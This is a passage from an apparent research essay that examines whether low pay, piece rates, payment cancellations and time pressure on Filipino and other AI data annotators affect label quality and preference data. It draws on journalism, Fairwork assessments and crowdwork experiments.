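González Barman, Lohse and de Regt defend this position with arguments from the philosophy of science. They argue that comparing viewpoints exposes assumptions that are hard to see from inside any one of them, and that people's place in society affects what they notice. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy centred on males until more women entered the field and drew attention to females' behaviour. They add that individual evaluators need not be balanced, because balance can come from combining people with clear and differing views. They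 answer the objection that admitting moral values makes the results less objective by arguing that objectivity can rest on a process people have reason to trust, even if values play a part in it.

They also list evaluators who deliberately reward harmful answers among the risks of feedback training. This complicates the argument, because some disagreement comes from sabotage or misreading, and a developer who wants to preserve differences of outlook needs a way to distinguish those cases.

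Sometimes a minority of annotators understands the text better because they have local knowledge. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, expect automated moderation to struggle with mixed languages and with new forms such as Sheng, a variety of Swahili. They want companies to use workers' cultural knowledge to make up for this weakness. Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English, would presumably cause similar trouble.

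### Low-cost human labels matter less each year

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) put this view most bluntly in *Sweatshop data is over*. They argue that cheap, repetitive labelling was enough while models lacked basic skills, but that by mid-2025 models had those skills and were struggling with longer jobs, such as managing a large software project. To learn such a job, a model has to attempt it repeatedly in a realistic software environment that scores the results. Building these environments takes specialists working full-time for months, and even skilled contractors can't do it by working intermittently. They conclude that labels from people earning a few dollars an hour add little.

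The three run Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, so they have a financial interest in promoting them. But other companies are making the same bet. In its account of who builds training environments, Epoch AI, a research group, mentions Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which it describes as traditional data providers. AI feedback is also far cheaper than human labels, which encourages the same shift.

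Besiroglu and colleagues concede that a simple scoring script could not determine whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Where no program can check an answer, a person or another model still has to judge it. A company might well hire lawyers to judge legal arguments, but it is less likely to hire them to judge whether a chatbot sounds friendly.

Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the big money has moved to expert data, but reports that low-paid tasks are booming in places such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Miceli told Perrigo that the data workforce is not shrinking, and that people who once moderated content or labelled data now check whether existing models work as intended. This is good evidence that the jobs remain, but weaker evidence that the workers' labels still have as much influence, because a company could employ more annotators every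 year and still rely less on their labels. Yang's interviewees said instead that AI has left them with less work, and that the remaining tasks are harder and slower. If that is typical, there may be fewer human labels in future, but each may matter more.

### Fairness is a separate argument

Filipino organisers tend to argue from workers' rights. According to Ecaldre, the BPO Industry Employees Network, which represents outsourcing workers, holds that a platform cannot escape labour standards by calling people contractors while controlling their work through apps and algorithms. This argument applies equally to good and bad annotators. Workers quoted in Teerakowitkajorn's essay blame a system "designed to make Filipino labor cheap and easy to exploit", a complaint that also doesn't depend on how accurate their labels are.

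Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers, assessed Appen's site in Cavite on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, but not on label accuracy. Appen scored 4 out of 10. Its basic rate of about 644 pesos a day was above the regional minimum of 560, but Fairwork did not find enough evidence that workers earned a living wage. Appen's managers and the IBON Foundation, the source of the living-wage figure, disagreed about how to apply it, and studies of label quality cannot resolve that disagreement. The managers wanted to apply the figure to a whole family's earnings. The foundation recommended applying it to each worker, because it would be impossible to estimate how many earners each family had.

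Getting better labels can even harm workers. Appen's content moderators have a tool that blurs disturbing images, but its managers acknowledged to Fairwork that when the blur interferes with accurate work, moderators have "no choice but to unblur the image". *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) similarly found that the pursuit of quality subjected full-time annotators to layers of scrutiny and immense pressure.

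Many advocates use both arguments, since companies may act from self-interest when appeals to fairness fail. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) examines whether more accurate labels give developers an incentive to improve working conditions. Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association of Kenya, talks mostly about pay and rights in an interview with the AI Now Institute, but adds that she "might have better feedback" if she knew what she was helping to build. Relying on the quality argument alone is risky. If an experiment found that doubling pay made no difference to the labels, a company that cared only about quality would have no reason to pay more, even though the fairness argument for a living wage would be just as strong.

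### Which views can be true together

Even if much of the disagreement among annotators is genuine, poor conditions can spoil labels and may distort the disagreement too. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) notes that wages affect who chooses to do the work, and so whose opinions the data contains. Workers with insecure jobs may also keep their opinions to themselves. According to *Whose Ground Truth?*, workers facing an ambiguous item tend to guess what the client would think. An annotator who finds the missing "po" rude might therefore mark the reply acceptable to protect an accuracy score, and nobody would know they disagreed.

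Careless labels are hard to tell from sincere ones, because either can produce a three-to-two vote. One remedy is to show annotators the same items again later. People who were rushing will change their answers more often than people with a settled opinion. The platforms Miceli and Posada studied already repeat items, though they use a changed answer as grounds for treating the work as spam. The method won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because that annotator's labels will be consistent.

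Someone can also be concerned about working conditions and still trust the labeling process, up to a point. Rushed workers might make many mistakes that reviewers then catch. The workers would lose pay and the client would lose time, but the model would be unharmed. Some working conditions are also part of a good process. The developers Miceli and Posada interviewed agreed that outsourcing firms cost more than platforms and deliver better labels, partly because the same people stay on a project from start to finish. The main dispute is over errors that annotators share, because a vote or a reviewer with the same habits may miss them.

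Majority voting and respect for disagreement are harder to reconcile. Both sides could accept using a majority vote to decide where a cyclist is in a picture, and keeping every opinion on whether a reply is rude. But someone has to decide which tasks should be settled by vote. Safety labels are a difficult case because annotators may disagree about a message that a filter must either block or let through.

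The claim that cheap human labels are losing importance is compatible with any of the other views, because it concerns how much the labels affect the model. If that effect is small enough, the disagreement among the other views matters little for AI, though it would still matter a great deal to the annotators.

### Five questions of fact

The views lead to different expectations on five questions:

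1. Does low or uncertain pay lower the quality of labels? Labour researchers expect better pay to improve them. Vendors who trust their screening and review would expect little change.
2. Does time pressure change which answers annotators prefer? Review and voting can cope with random slips, but would struggle with a shared pull towards answers that look good at a glance.
3. Does quality control correct mistakes, or does it teach annotators to give the expected answer? Vendors expect the former. Miceli and Posada describe the latter, which would also hide the disagreement that other researchers want to keep.
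4. Do Filipino annotators judge differently from annotators elsewhere? People who value disagreement expect differences on matters such as politeness and offence. A vendor would expect clear instructions to remove most of them.
5. How much do flawed labels change the trained model? Besiroglu and colleagues would expect very little effect from cheap labels, while AWU-CWA and TechEquity expect riskier systems.

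## Does low or uncertain pay lower the quality of labels?

Reporters have documented low and unreliable pay among Filipino annotators, but they did not measure the quality of the labels. Researchers have measured how pay affects the quality of work on small online tasks, but mostly with workers in other countries. Any answer about Filipino annotators has to combine these two kinds of evidence, and the connection between them is weakest for preference labels.

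### What Remotasks paid

The fullest account of annotators' pay in the Philippines is *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (Tan and Cabato, 2023), a Washington Post investigation of Remotasks. Tan and Cabato interviewed 36 current and former workers, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Charisse, 23, said she spent four hours on a task meant to earn her $2 and received 30 cents. Jackie, 26, expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. Benz, 36, had earned more than $150 when the platform removed him, and he never got the money. Workers said they often earned far less than the minimum wage, which ranged from $6 to $10 a day depending on the region, though they sometimes earned more.

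People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so payment problems could have been less common across the whole platform than among the workers interviewed. But the Post also gained access to an internal messaging system, where supervisors often announced late or missing payments, sometimes more than once a month on the same project. Some supervisors told workers that their work was inaccurate or late, while others gave no reason.

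Rates had also fallen. Workers said they could earn as much as $200 a week in the early days. A former employee of Scale AI's Philippine affiliate said pay on some projects dropped from $10 a task to less than one cent in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. A "task" can be a long video or a single image, so hourly earnings may have fallen less than pay per task.

Finished work went through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluated it. If those teams rejected the work, the worker might have to redo it, accept "compensation" of as little as 2% of the original payment, or go unpaid. Remotasks' terms let it withhold payment or close an account over work it considered inaccurate. Complaining was also risky. Joseph, a worker in Cagayan de Oro, said he confronted a supervisor in 2020 about not being paid for tasks he had completed, and could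 not get into his account the next day.

Scale AI's spokesperson, Anna Franko, told the Post that "delays or interruptions to payments are exceedingly rare" and that trained specialists respond to pay disputes. The former employee said executives sometimes told staff to assure workers that the company was fixing a payment problem when it wasn't, or to send them to a help centre that everyone knew was useless.

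Fairwork gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 in 2023, and paying workers in full was one of the standards Remotasks failed. Franko called the result disappointing. Du and Okolo note that none of 15 platforms Fairwork assessed did better than the "bare minimum". Jonas Valente, an Oxford researcher, told the Post that Scale AI leaves much of the cost of quality control to individual workers. Yang found the same on Chinese platforms.

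Much of the work the Post investigated involved images and video, and Tan and Cabato don't give separate pay figures for people who edited text.

### Later reports from the Philippines

Later reporting suggests that low pay continued. Delmar, the worker Liljas visited in Cagayan de Oro, was drawing coloured lines along the lanes in 179 road images. The job would take about an hour and pay about 50 US cents, or about 20 seconds and less than a third of a cent per image. Eight hours at that rate would earn him about $4, less than the lowest regional minimum wage in the Post's range.

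One widely reported figure seems to make the workers' pay look better than it often was. Rappler reports that the congressman who questioned the labour department in 2023 said Scale AI's Filipino workers earned 341 to 568 pesos a day, just under the Metro Manila minimum of 573 to 610. The 341 to 568 pesos converts to $6 to $10, which is the Post's range for the legal minimum wage. The congressman seems to have mistaken that minimum for what the workers earned.

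In a 2025 report by the news site Equal Times, Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported pay below the legal minimum, with no health insurance or paid leave. Silva cites the report in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 article for the research group SOMO. Scale AI told SOMO that "guardrails" keep Remotasks workers' earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Outsiders can't check this claim without knowing how many hours people work and how many of their tasks reviewers reject.

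### Why a piece rate can reward haste

Remotasks workers complained about low rates, payment by the task, late payment and rejected work. Each could have a different effect on how carefully people work. To separate these effects, suppose a platform pays 10 cents for each task that reviewers accept, and one annotator works carefully while another rushes.

| | Careful annotator | Hasty annotator |
|---|---|---|
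| Time per task | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Tasks per hour | 10 | 30 |
| Share accepted | 95% | 70% |
| Hourly earnings at 10 cents a task | $0.95 | $2.10 |
| Hourly earnings at 20 cents a task | $1.90 | $4.20 |

The hasty annotator finishes three times as many tasks, so careful work earns more only if reviewers accept less than about 32% of the hasty work (0.95 / 3). Doubling the rate per task doesn't change this, because it doubles both annotators' incomes. Hourly pay would remove the reward for rushing, but also the reward for care unless a supervisor checked the work.

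Platforms know about this problem. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Remotasks tied each worker's pay to both speed and accuracy, and typically had a second layer of workers review the labels. The threat of losing an account is another check. In the example, rushing earns an extra $1.15 an hour, so an annotator who stood to lose $150, as Benz did, would have to rush for about 130 hours to make up for it. They would also lose all future earnings from the platform. But that threat encourages care only if workers believe that bad work gets people banned and good work doesn't, and Joseph's experience would have given them reason to doubt that.

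### Higher pay often buys more work

The best-known experiment on this question found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts (2009) built a website modelled on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid visitors to put jumbled traffic-camera photographs in order. The photographs were taken two seconds apart, so the task was hard when traffic was slow. The researchers assigned visitors to one of three pay grades without their knowledge. Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the amount of work people agreed to do rose steadily with pay but their accuracy did not measurably improve, so people who were doing the task badly handed in more bad work.

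Part of the explanation may be that people base their idea of fair pay on what they are offered. When Mason and Watts asked participants afterwards what the task should pay, those who had earned more named higher amounts, and people in every group tended to name more than they had received. The highest-paid participants could therefore feel as underpaid as the lowest-paid.

Several later studies had similar results. The review *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* lists two others in which financial incentives did not make data more accurate. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, better pay made workers more satisfied and less likely to drop out, but did not improve their performance. Pay also affects whether people do the work at all. In *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental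 Behavioral Research*, only one person completed a long learning task in 12 hours when it paid 25 cents.

Low pay may be less likely to drive careful annotators away in the Philippines. Paul, a 25-year-old Remotasks worker, told the Post in July 2023 that he had decided to quit over unpaid work. A month later he was still there because he didn't know where else to go. Where people have few alternatives, a platform can pay very little and still keep careful annotators, along with others who no longer try to do the work well.

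*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) studied Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, which brings it closer to Filipino conditions than most of this research. According to the review, pay generally made no difference to internal consistency (whether a person gives compatible answers to related questions). Short summaries that readers posted at the time mention an exception: pay did affect quality once it was close to the minimum wage. If so, experiments that compare one very low rate with another could miss the benefit of decent pay. But internal consistency measures questionnaire answers, and a worker who answers consistently could still draw boxes in the wrong place when labeling images.

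Robertson and Yoon reached the opposite conclusion in *You Get What You Pay For*. They tested several pay schemes on Mechanical Turk and found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention. Workers tend to agree. One quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* wrote that if a task is underpaid, people "will probably rush through" to bring their earnings up to a decent hourly rate. Workers have an interest in saying this, but the example above shows the same incentive.

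### When higher pay improves the work

Experiments in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) partly explain the disagreement. The researchers asked 1,000 American Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone got a base payment of 50 cents. Some also received an extra dollar however well they did, and others could earn the dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered only the base payment.

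Paying more improved the work even with no conditions attached, but the improvement was modest given that total pay had tripled. The conditional bonus produced the same improvement for less money, at an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. In a related experiment, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect.

The researchers then tried three other tasks. When workers had to say whether two pictures were identical, tripling the guaranteed pay again raised the number of correct answers, and a bonus for accuracy raised it further. But bonuses made almost no difference when workers copied out handwriting, where they already got 95% of words right, or transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech. Accuracy on the speech clips was only 75%, so workers had plenty of room to improve but probably couldn't understand the speakers well enough to do so.

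Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if trying harder produces better work. In proofreading, people who spent longer found more mistakes (0.42 more per extra minute), while people who spent longer on the handwriting or speech tasks did no better. Ho and colleagues suggest that a client can test for this by running a small pilot at a fixed rate and plotting time against quality.

People probably draw lanes or boxes on a street scene more accurately when they try harder, since the task resembles comparing pictures. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* reports the one experiment that used paid image annotators, and its results support this. In it, 307 people labelled images for £4.50, and some could earn an extra £3 for accuracy. Those offered the bonus were more accurate, as were those given clear rules instead of vague standards. Because the £3 rewarded accuracy,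 the experiment can't show whether a plain pay rise would have worked as well.

When annotators choose between two chatbot answers, extra time may help with some comparisons but not others. With more time on the ice question, an annotator may look up why ice floats and discover that the answer about air bubbles is wrong. More money could pay for that time. But if the annotator has to say which of two correct answers sounds friendlier, ten more minutes may not improve the label.

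Higher pay improved proofreading but not the ordering of photographs. Ho and colleagues think this is because their workers were unsure how good the work had to be, so those who could earn more tried harder to be safe. Earlier experiments had used easy tasks or given fuller instructions.

The number of tasks available may also matter. Ho and colleagues let each person do a task only once, while Mason and Watts let people continue. Suppose the 10-cent task in the earlier example is a one-off and other work pays $1 an hour. Rushing saves four minutes, worth 6.7 cents elsewhere, but lowers the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, which costs 2.5 cents on average, so the worker earns more by rushing. If the task pays 30 cents, that lower chance costs 7.5 cents, and the worker earns more by taking care. On a platform with a long queue of similar tasks, though, a higher rate also makes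 the four minutes more valuable, because the worker can spend them on more tasks at that rate, and taking care no longer earns more. Remotasks was closer to the long queue, at least when it had enough work to give out.

Most of these results come from Americans, and a dollar is worth more to someone in Delmar's position, though that may not make a bonus more effective. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* (2024) re-examined an experiment in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and compared workers in the United States and India. It concludes that money's advantage over psychological encouragement, such as telling people how well others did, is larger in wealthy Western societies. The comparison doesn't show that money motivates Indians or Filipinos less in absolute terms, and pressing keys takes no judgment. But it is a reason not to assume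 that an effect measured in Americans would be the same size in Mindanao.

### Pay cuts, late payment and hourly pay

Changes in pay may affect label quality more than the level of pay does. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus for good work did not affect quality by itself. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. Filipino annotators who had earned 2020 rates might therefore have worked less carefully after the 2021 cuts than newcomers earning the same pay. Scale AI could have checked this against its review records.

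Ho and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment with hourly pay. Gilchrist and colleagues hired people on the freelance marketplace oDesk for jobs of about three hours. Workers who accepted $3 an hour and then unexpectedly received $4 performed better than those promised either $3 or $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect on Mechanical Turk and did not find it, though their tasks took less than nine minutes on average.

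None of these experiments varied how late the money arrived. If a platform always pays in the end, a delay doesn't change whether careful or hasty work pays better, so it may have little direct effect on labels. It could still lower their quality by driving out people who can't wait, or by convincing workers that the platform will never pay. Late payment without an explanation also deprives annotators of feedback. Someone who learns six weeks later that a batch earned less than expected can't tell which labels were wrong.

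There is even less evidence on whether hourly pay produces better labels than a piece rate. Ho and colleagues cite a well-known study from outside data work, in which performance at a car-glass company improved after it began paying for each unit installed instead of by the hour. That finding may not apply to labeling, because an AI company may never notice a careless label, whereas a customer soon notices a badly fitted windscreen.

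In 2020 Remotasks invited Venezuelan workers to join Remotasks Plus, which promised a minimum hourly wage and bonuses, and it later extended the scheme worldwide. Workers told MIT Technology Review that the platform undercounted their hours and held them to higher standards, with a greater risk of suspension for being slow or imprecise. It also stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week. Scale AI cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the scheme that April. An hourly wage with speed targets may put as much pressure on annotators as a piece rate, because slow workers can lose their jobs rather than a few cents of pay.

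### Fear of rejection can improve work

The proofreading experiment found evidence against the common complaint that uncertain pay leads to bad work. Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base pay as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of rejection had apparently made the workers without the guarantee more careful. The study of pay and dropout also attributes the quality of work at very low pay partly to the risk of rejection.

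Ho and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A worker chooses the level of quality q that maximizes

p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are how likely the worker thinks each payment is for work of quality q. A guarantee makes the base payment almost certain at any quality, so it no longer gives the worker a reason to try harder.

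The model also implies that arbitrary non-payment has the opposite effect from fair rejection. Suppose workers believe that the platform will withhold half of all payments, regardless of the quality of the work. Extra care then raises their expected pay by only half as much as before but takes just as much effort, so they should take less care. A platform may get better labels from poorly paid workers if its reviewers reject bad work and accept good work, but cancelling payments without explanation is unfair to workers and weakens their incentive to take care.

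The Post's reporting suggests that Remotasks had several layers of review but also cancelled payments without saying why. Nobody outside the company can tell which had the stronger effect on the labels.

Unclear instructions can make even an honest rejection seem arbitrary. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan annotator on Appen's platform, showed MIT Technology Review a satellite picture of dense forest with a key that read "tree" and "not trees" and no other instructions. The platform had rejected every answer she tried. More effort could not have helped her without an explanation of what the client wanted. Mechanical Turk workers in one survey were also frustrated by unexplained rejections, and said they preferred reasonable, reliable payments to very high but uncertain ones.

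### Paying for judgments with no checkable answer

Rejection works less well for preference labels, because a reviewer can't look up which answer is better. Suppose a reviewer accepts a label only when it matches their own choice. If careful people agree about 73% of the time, as OpenAI's contractors did, the reviewer will accept about 73% of careful labels and half of the labels chosen by coin flip.

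At the rates in the earlier example, careful labelling then earns 73 cents an hour, while flipping a coin at two minutes per task earns $1.50. Careful work would pay better only if reviewers accepted less than about 24% of the hasty labels, and they accept even random labels more often than that. To fix the problem, a company has to judge each annotator on many items together or stop paying by the piece, because rejecting individual labels can't fix it.

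*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 90 people on the research platform Prolific chose the safer of two chatbot answers for each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the test questions looked like the others. In this group, those who passed chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the remaining seven prompts, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the other half, the test questions told people which answer to choose, and the gap was smaller, at 90.3% and 83.3%.

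Of these experiments, this one is the closest to feedback training, but it doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work. All 90 people were offered the same bonus, and those who passed may already have been more careful. The researchers also chose pairs for which a reward model's confidence in the answer was at least 90%. Test questions using pairs that careful annotators disagree on would penalize some of them for an honest opinion.

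The other paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is mainly mathematical and compares two ways of paying annotators based on checked samples. A company can give a bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or it can raise pay steadily with an annotator's average score. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could see effort directly, but checking more labels reduces the loss. Checking four times as many labels cuts the loss to about a quarter when pay rises steadily, and to a little under half with a pass mark. Annotators comfortably above a pass mark can ease off until they only just clear it, whereas every lapse lowers their pay when it depends on their average score. The result assumes that annotators calculate in this way, but someone who has just lost a day's pay without explanation may not trust the pay scale enough to respond to it.

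Companies can also pay people for agreeing with each other. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes the researchers' figures: the two best schemes, one of which penalized workers who disagreed with the others, each added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. The questions had correct answers, so predicting the majority was a sensible way to find them. On a matter of opinion, such as the missing "po", the same payment would give annotators another reason to hide a minority view.

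If poor pay does make preference annotators careless, the effect on the labels depends on how they choose answers when they don't read them. The golden-questions paper includes a model in which an annotator gives some items full attention and picks at random on the rest. Suppose annotators do this on half of their items in the ice example. The share who choose the answer about air bubbles falls from 72% to 61%. The reward model still scores that answer higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.94 to about 0.45. If careless annotators instead pick whichever answer is longer, the gap will grow.

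## Does time pressure change which answers annotators prefer?

Piece rates give annotators one reason to hurry. Those on a fixed monthly wage earn nothing extra by finishing a task early, but they may still have to meet an output target and a time limit.

### Tool time in Imus

The fullest account of such a workplace in the Philippines comes from Fairwork, which assessed Appen's site in Imus, Cavite, between September 2024 and October 2025. Appen employed about 1,400 data workers there when the assessment began. The researchers surveyed 129 of them, interviewed 14, visited the site and met its managers. Participants volunteered, so the survey percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

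Workers earn a fixed ₱16,222.73 a month before deductions, or about $278, including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. In the survey, 21% said they always worried about covering their living costs, and 5% said they never did. Appen sets targets for output and quality, which one in five respondents struggled to meet. Supervisors reprimanded them when they fell short. Workers who keep missing their targets go through a "performance improvement programme" and can eventually lose their jobs.

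Some projects also measure "tool time", the time a worker spends submitting tasks, and count the worker as idle after two minutes without activity. On certain projects, workers must log eight hours of active time to qualify for their 30 minutes of paid breaks, though a normal shift is no longer than eight hours. Interviewees said they were afraid to take their full breaks or leave their computers. Marites, a 34-year-old annotator whose name Fairwork changed, said people ask colleagues to "hit our mouse" while they go to the toilet. Carlos, 37, said managers expect overtime from anyone who misses the tool-time target, even if a power cut was the cause, and that a colleague got a warning for resting his eyes.

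The assessment did not examine whether the clock affects labels, but the clock could penalise slow reading. Someone who read a long text for five minutes without touching the mouse would log three minutes of idle time. Marites' account suggests that scrolling or nudging the mouse may be enough to count as active. Output targets are harder to get around. Marites tags items in thousands of images a day, and even 2,000 in eight hours would leave about 14 seconds for each.

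Workers also have reasons not to complain about the pace. Their contracts last only as long as the client's project. Nearly half of those surveyed had been at Appen for three years or more, but Appen does not offer them permanent contracts. When a client has no work, Appen can put people on unpaid "mandatory time off". Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, though Marites had at times spent months on it. One worker told the researchers that people who say they can't handle the workload risk losing their jobs.

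Appen made 15 changes during the assessment and finished with the score of 4 out of 10. Nine concern content moderators, whose support now includes psychological assessments, regular check-ins, counselling and ten extra days of paid leave a year. Appen also improved appeals against dismissals and quality audits, set up a monthly workers' forum, updated its induction material, removed trade union membership from the data it collects on staff, and stopped using the monitoring software Time Doctor. The list includes no change to tool time or output targets.

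The people in Fairwork's account tag images and moderate content. The assessment does not mention anyone in Imus ranking chatbot answers under the same time pressure.

### Two to five minutes per answer

Most accounts of time limits on rating chatbot answers come from the United States, where Appen also supplied workers to Google. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, cites documents showing that raters could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, then Google's chatbot. Contractors said they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any specific expertise.

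Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023) later said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. According to Stackhouse, an automated system could lock out anyone who took too long, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could return a task that allowed too little time, but returning too many could also get them locked out. *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a more extreme example from Stackhouse, in which raters had two minutes for something that would take 15 to check.

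Google denied that AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said Appen handled performance reviews. It also said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been judging tone or presentation, and that ratings don't directly affect its models' output. Stackhouse was a union member campaigning for better conditions and may have picked the worst cases, but the three-minute deadlines also appear in the documents Alba describes.

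Errors could also get through because of the instructions raters received. In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said they did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. One example answer in the guidelines, about Michael Jackson, dated the film "Moonwalker" to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google called this error minor. Even a rater with plenty of time could therefore have followed the instructions and approved the answer.

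Workers made similar complaints in a later survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which the Communications Workers of America published. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. Skipping may protect an honest annotator's accuracy, but it leaves the longest tasks to people who are willing to rush them.

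One contractor who checked facts for Google through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had five minutes per task and described feeling like "a factory worker for knowledge". A former Outlier worker had to read, grade and comment on essay-length text in about the same time. A worker at Telus said that anyone who took ten minutes on a five-minute task would be paid for only five. Under a rule like that, hourly workers have the same reason to rush as workers paid per task.

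According to the Communications Workers of America, Google also stopped encouraging raters to pass specialised answers to someone with more knowledge in late 2024, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge whether it is fluent and well laid out, so the new policy may give those qualities more weight.

The closest Philippine parallel is about writing answers instead of rating them. Alba reports that the outsourcing firm Accenture had staff write creative responses for Bard and file as many as possible each day, and that some of the writers were in Manila. It isn't clear whether the Manila writers were also meant to file as many as possible. Filipinos who rate answers for Outlier may well face the same time limits as American raters, but that is an inference.

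### How long a comparison takes

A five-minute limit may be more than enough or far too short, depending on the answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. They averaged just under a minute per item, with medians of 47 and 48 seconds. These times exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may omit some silent reading, as Appen's clock might.

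Evaluators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. A two-minute limit would give a rater less than a third of that time.

The same time limit could therefore be harmless for most items but seriously harmful for a few. Stackhouse said that the time allowed for AI tasks seemed random. If it was, a company can learn little about the damage from averages, because the most rushed tasks may also be those where errors are hardest to spot.

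### Random slips or a shared shortcut

Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies to preference labels. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence and chooses an answer once the evidence for it reaches a threshold. With the same threshold for both answers, and the noise set to 1, the chance of choosing A is

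P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

Here v is how strongly the evidence favours A on average, and a is the height of the threshold. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with 2va as the score gap.

Time pressure can lower the threshold, so that people decide on less evidence. In the ice example, halving the threshold would halve the gap from 0.94 to 0.47. The share choosing the air-bubble answer would fall from 72% to about 62%, and annotators would take roughly a quarter of the time. A lower threshold makes choices more random but does not change which answer most people prefer.

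In this version of the model, however, early and late evidence favor the same answer, which is often untrue when people read. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long and tidy, and notice its confident tone within a sentence or two, but may have to look something up to learn that air bubbles aren't why ice floats.

Suppose 80% of annotators who don't check the facts prefer the air-bubble answer based on its appearance, and everyone who checks chooses the other one. If 10% check, 72% of all annotators choose the air-bubble answer. If a tighter deadline stops them all from checking, the share rises to 80% and the score gap grows from 0.94 to 1.39. If a looser deadline allows 40% to check, the share falls to 48% and the correct answer scores slightly higher. In this example, haste causes systematic error because annotators who skip the check all rely on the same shortcut.

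### Confident and wordy answers

Annotators seem to take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Workers on Prolific then looked for errors in 1,500 answers, which included summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

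The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers' checks found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. An annotator choosing by tone would therefore have penalised the more accurate group of answers.

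In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked some workers to mark errors in 900 answers and others to give each answer an overall score. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take far more effort to check.

These workers were not obviously careless, and all had perfect approval records on Prolific. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, the workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark such answers as factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

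The researchers' checks found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, so a hurried annotator who trusted technical vocabulary would sometimes have judged correctly. Because the experiments did not vary how long workers had, they provide good evidence that workers take this shortcut but cannot show that time pressure makes them rely on it more.

The evidence on length has the same limitation. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors. People preferred human answers in most comparisons but still chose ChatGPT's 39% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to their wordy style.

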